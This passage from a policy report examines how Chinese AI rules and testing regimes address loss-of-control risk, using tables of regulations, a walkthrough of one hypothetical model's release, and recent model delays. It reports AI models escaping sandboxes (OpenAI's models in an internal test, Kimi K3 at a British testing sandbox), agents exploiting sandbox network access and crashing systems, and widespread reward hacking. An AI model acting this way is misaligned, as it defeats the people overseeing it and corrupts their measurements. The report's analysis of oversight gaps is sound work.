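| Generative AI standard, 2025 | Recommended, but used in filing | The developer or a hired assessor, then the regulators | No |
| Reporting of serious cybersecurity incidents, 2025 | Binding | The authorities that receive the reports | Only if an escape causes such an incident |
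| Company commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Nobody outside the companies | In general terms |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advisory | Nobody | Yes |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025 | Advisory body | It checks nobody | It discusses the risk |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Official guidance | No separate inspections known | Yes, in a broad sense |
| Agent safety standard | Planned, mandatory | Not yet known | Possibly |
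| Risk-grading standard | Planned | Not yet known | Possibly |
| General AI law | Planned, no official draft | Not yet known | Some scholars want it to |

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a frontier model that can write software and act as an agent. It plans to offer the model to the Chinese public and later publish the weights, the numbers needed to run or alter a copy.

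| Stage | Tests and checks for political and other forbidden content | Tests for escape, self-copying or deception |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sample each source, reject it if more than 5 percent is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter what remains | None |
| Training | Treat safe content as a main measure of quality; retest after changes | None, apart from the search for backdoors |
| Internal use | None until the company offers a service to the public | None |
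| Before launch | At least 2,000 risk questions, 500 to refuse and 500 to answer; a library of at least 10,000 keywords | None |
| Filing | Provincial review, then national review | None known |
| Public service | Monitor what users type; update keywords weekly and questions monthly; reassess after major updates | None; the agent guidelines ask for ways to detect and block misbehaviour |
| Publishing the weights | No separate test | None |

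The company could choose to do more. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a framework under which developers test for extreme dangers before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* says the laboratory "requires" such testing, but this is the laboratory's own rule, and other companies are free to ignore it.

The third row is the most worrying because the 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public. A company could run its model as an agent on its own computers for months before filing anything. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal test, and the same accident in Beijing would happen before the filing system applied.

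Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that the company would then have to report a serious incident to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for accidents of this kind. He found agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in another organisation's systems.

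All the models in those papers showed *reward hacking*, meaning they found ways to score well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI named it as a main cause of its own models' escape. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in June 2026 that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep training a model towards an imperfect goal. Chinese engineers therefore know about one of the main ways an accident could happen, and some publish on it, but no regulator requires them to measure reward hacking before launch.

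### Has a regulator stopped anyone?

The Chinese state is not known to have made a developer delay or withhold a model over the risk of losing control of it. Chinese models have been late or restricted for other reasons.

Regulators kept chatbots off the market for about six months in 2023, which shows that they can block a whole industry's products when they want to. But the rules they were finishing at the time were largely about content.

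In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai was worried about what people might do with the model. It also admitted that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were published, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

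The government became more involved that October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban the export of tools that generate malicious code. Before the rules were final, Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber abilities of new models and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it. An analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly regards offensive cyber abilities as strategic assets. Keeping those abilities from foreigners is a different aim from ensuring that developers can control their own models.

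Two later model delays had nothing to do with safety. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November 2026 release, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not appear until the middle of 2027. People familiar with the companies blamed American limits on computing power and new defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

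Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was the obvious candidate for official action over loss of control because it had got past a British testing sandbox in August. No Chinese regulator is known to have ordered Moonshot to withdraw or retest it.

Outsiders could have missed such an order. If a regulator quietly told a company to hold back a model that had tried to escape during testing, the public might hear only that the release was late. Companies are in contact with the internet regulator every week and sometimes every day, according to Cognitive Revolution, and much of that contact leaves no public record. Colville also reports that Z.ai took down a public list of security flaws its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.
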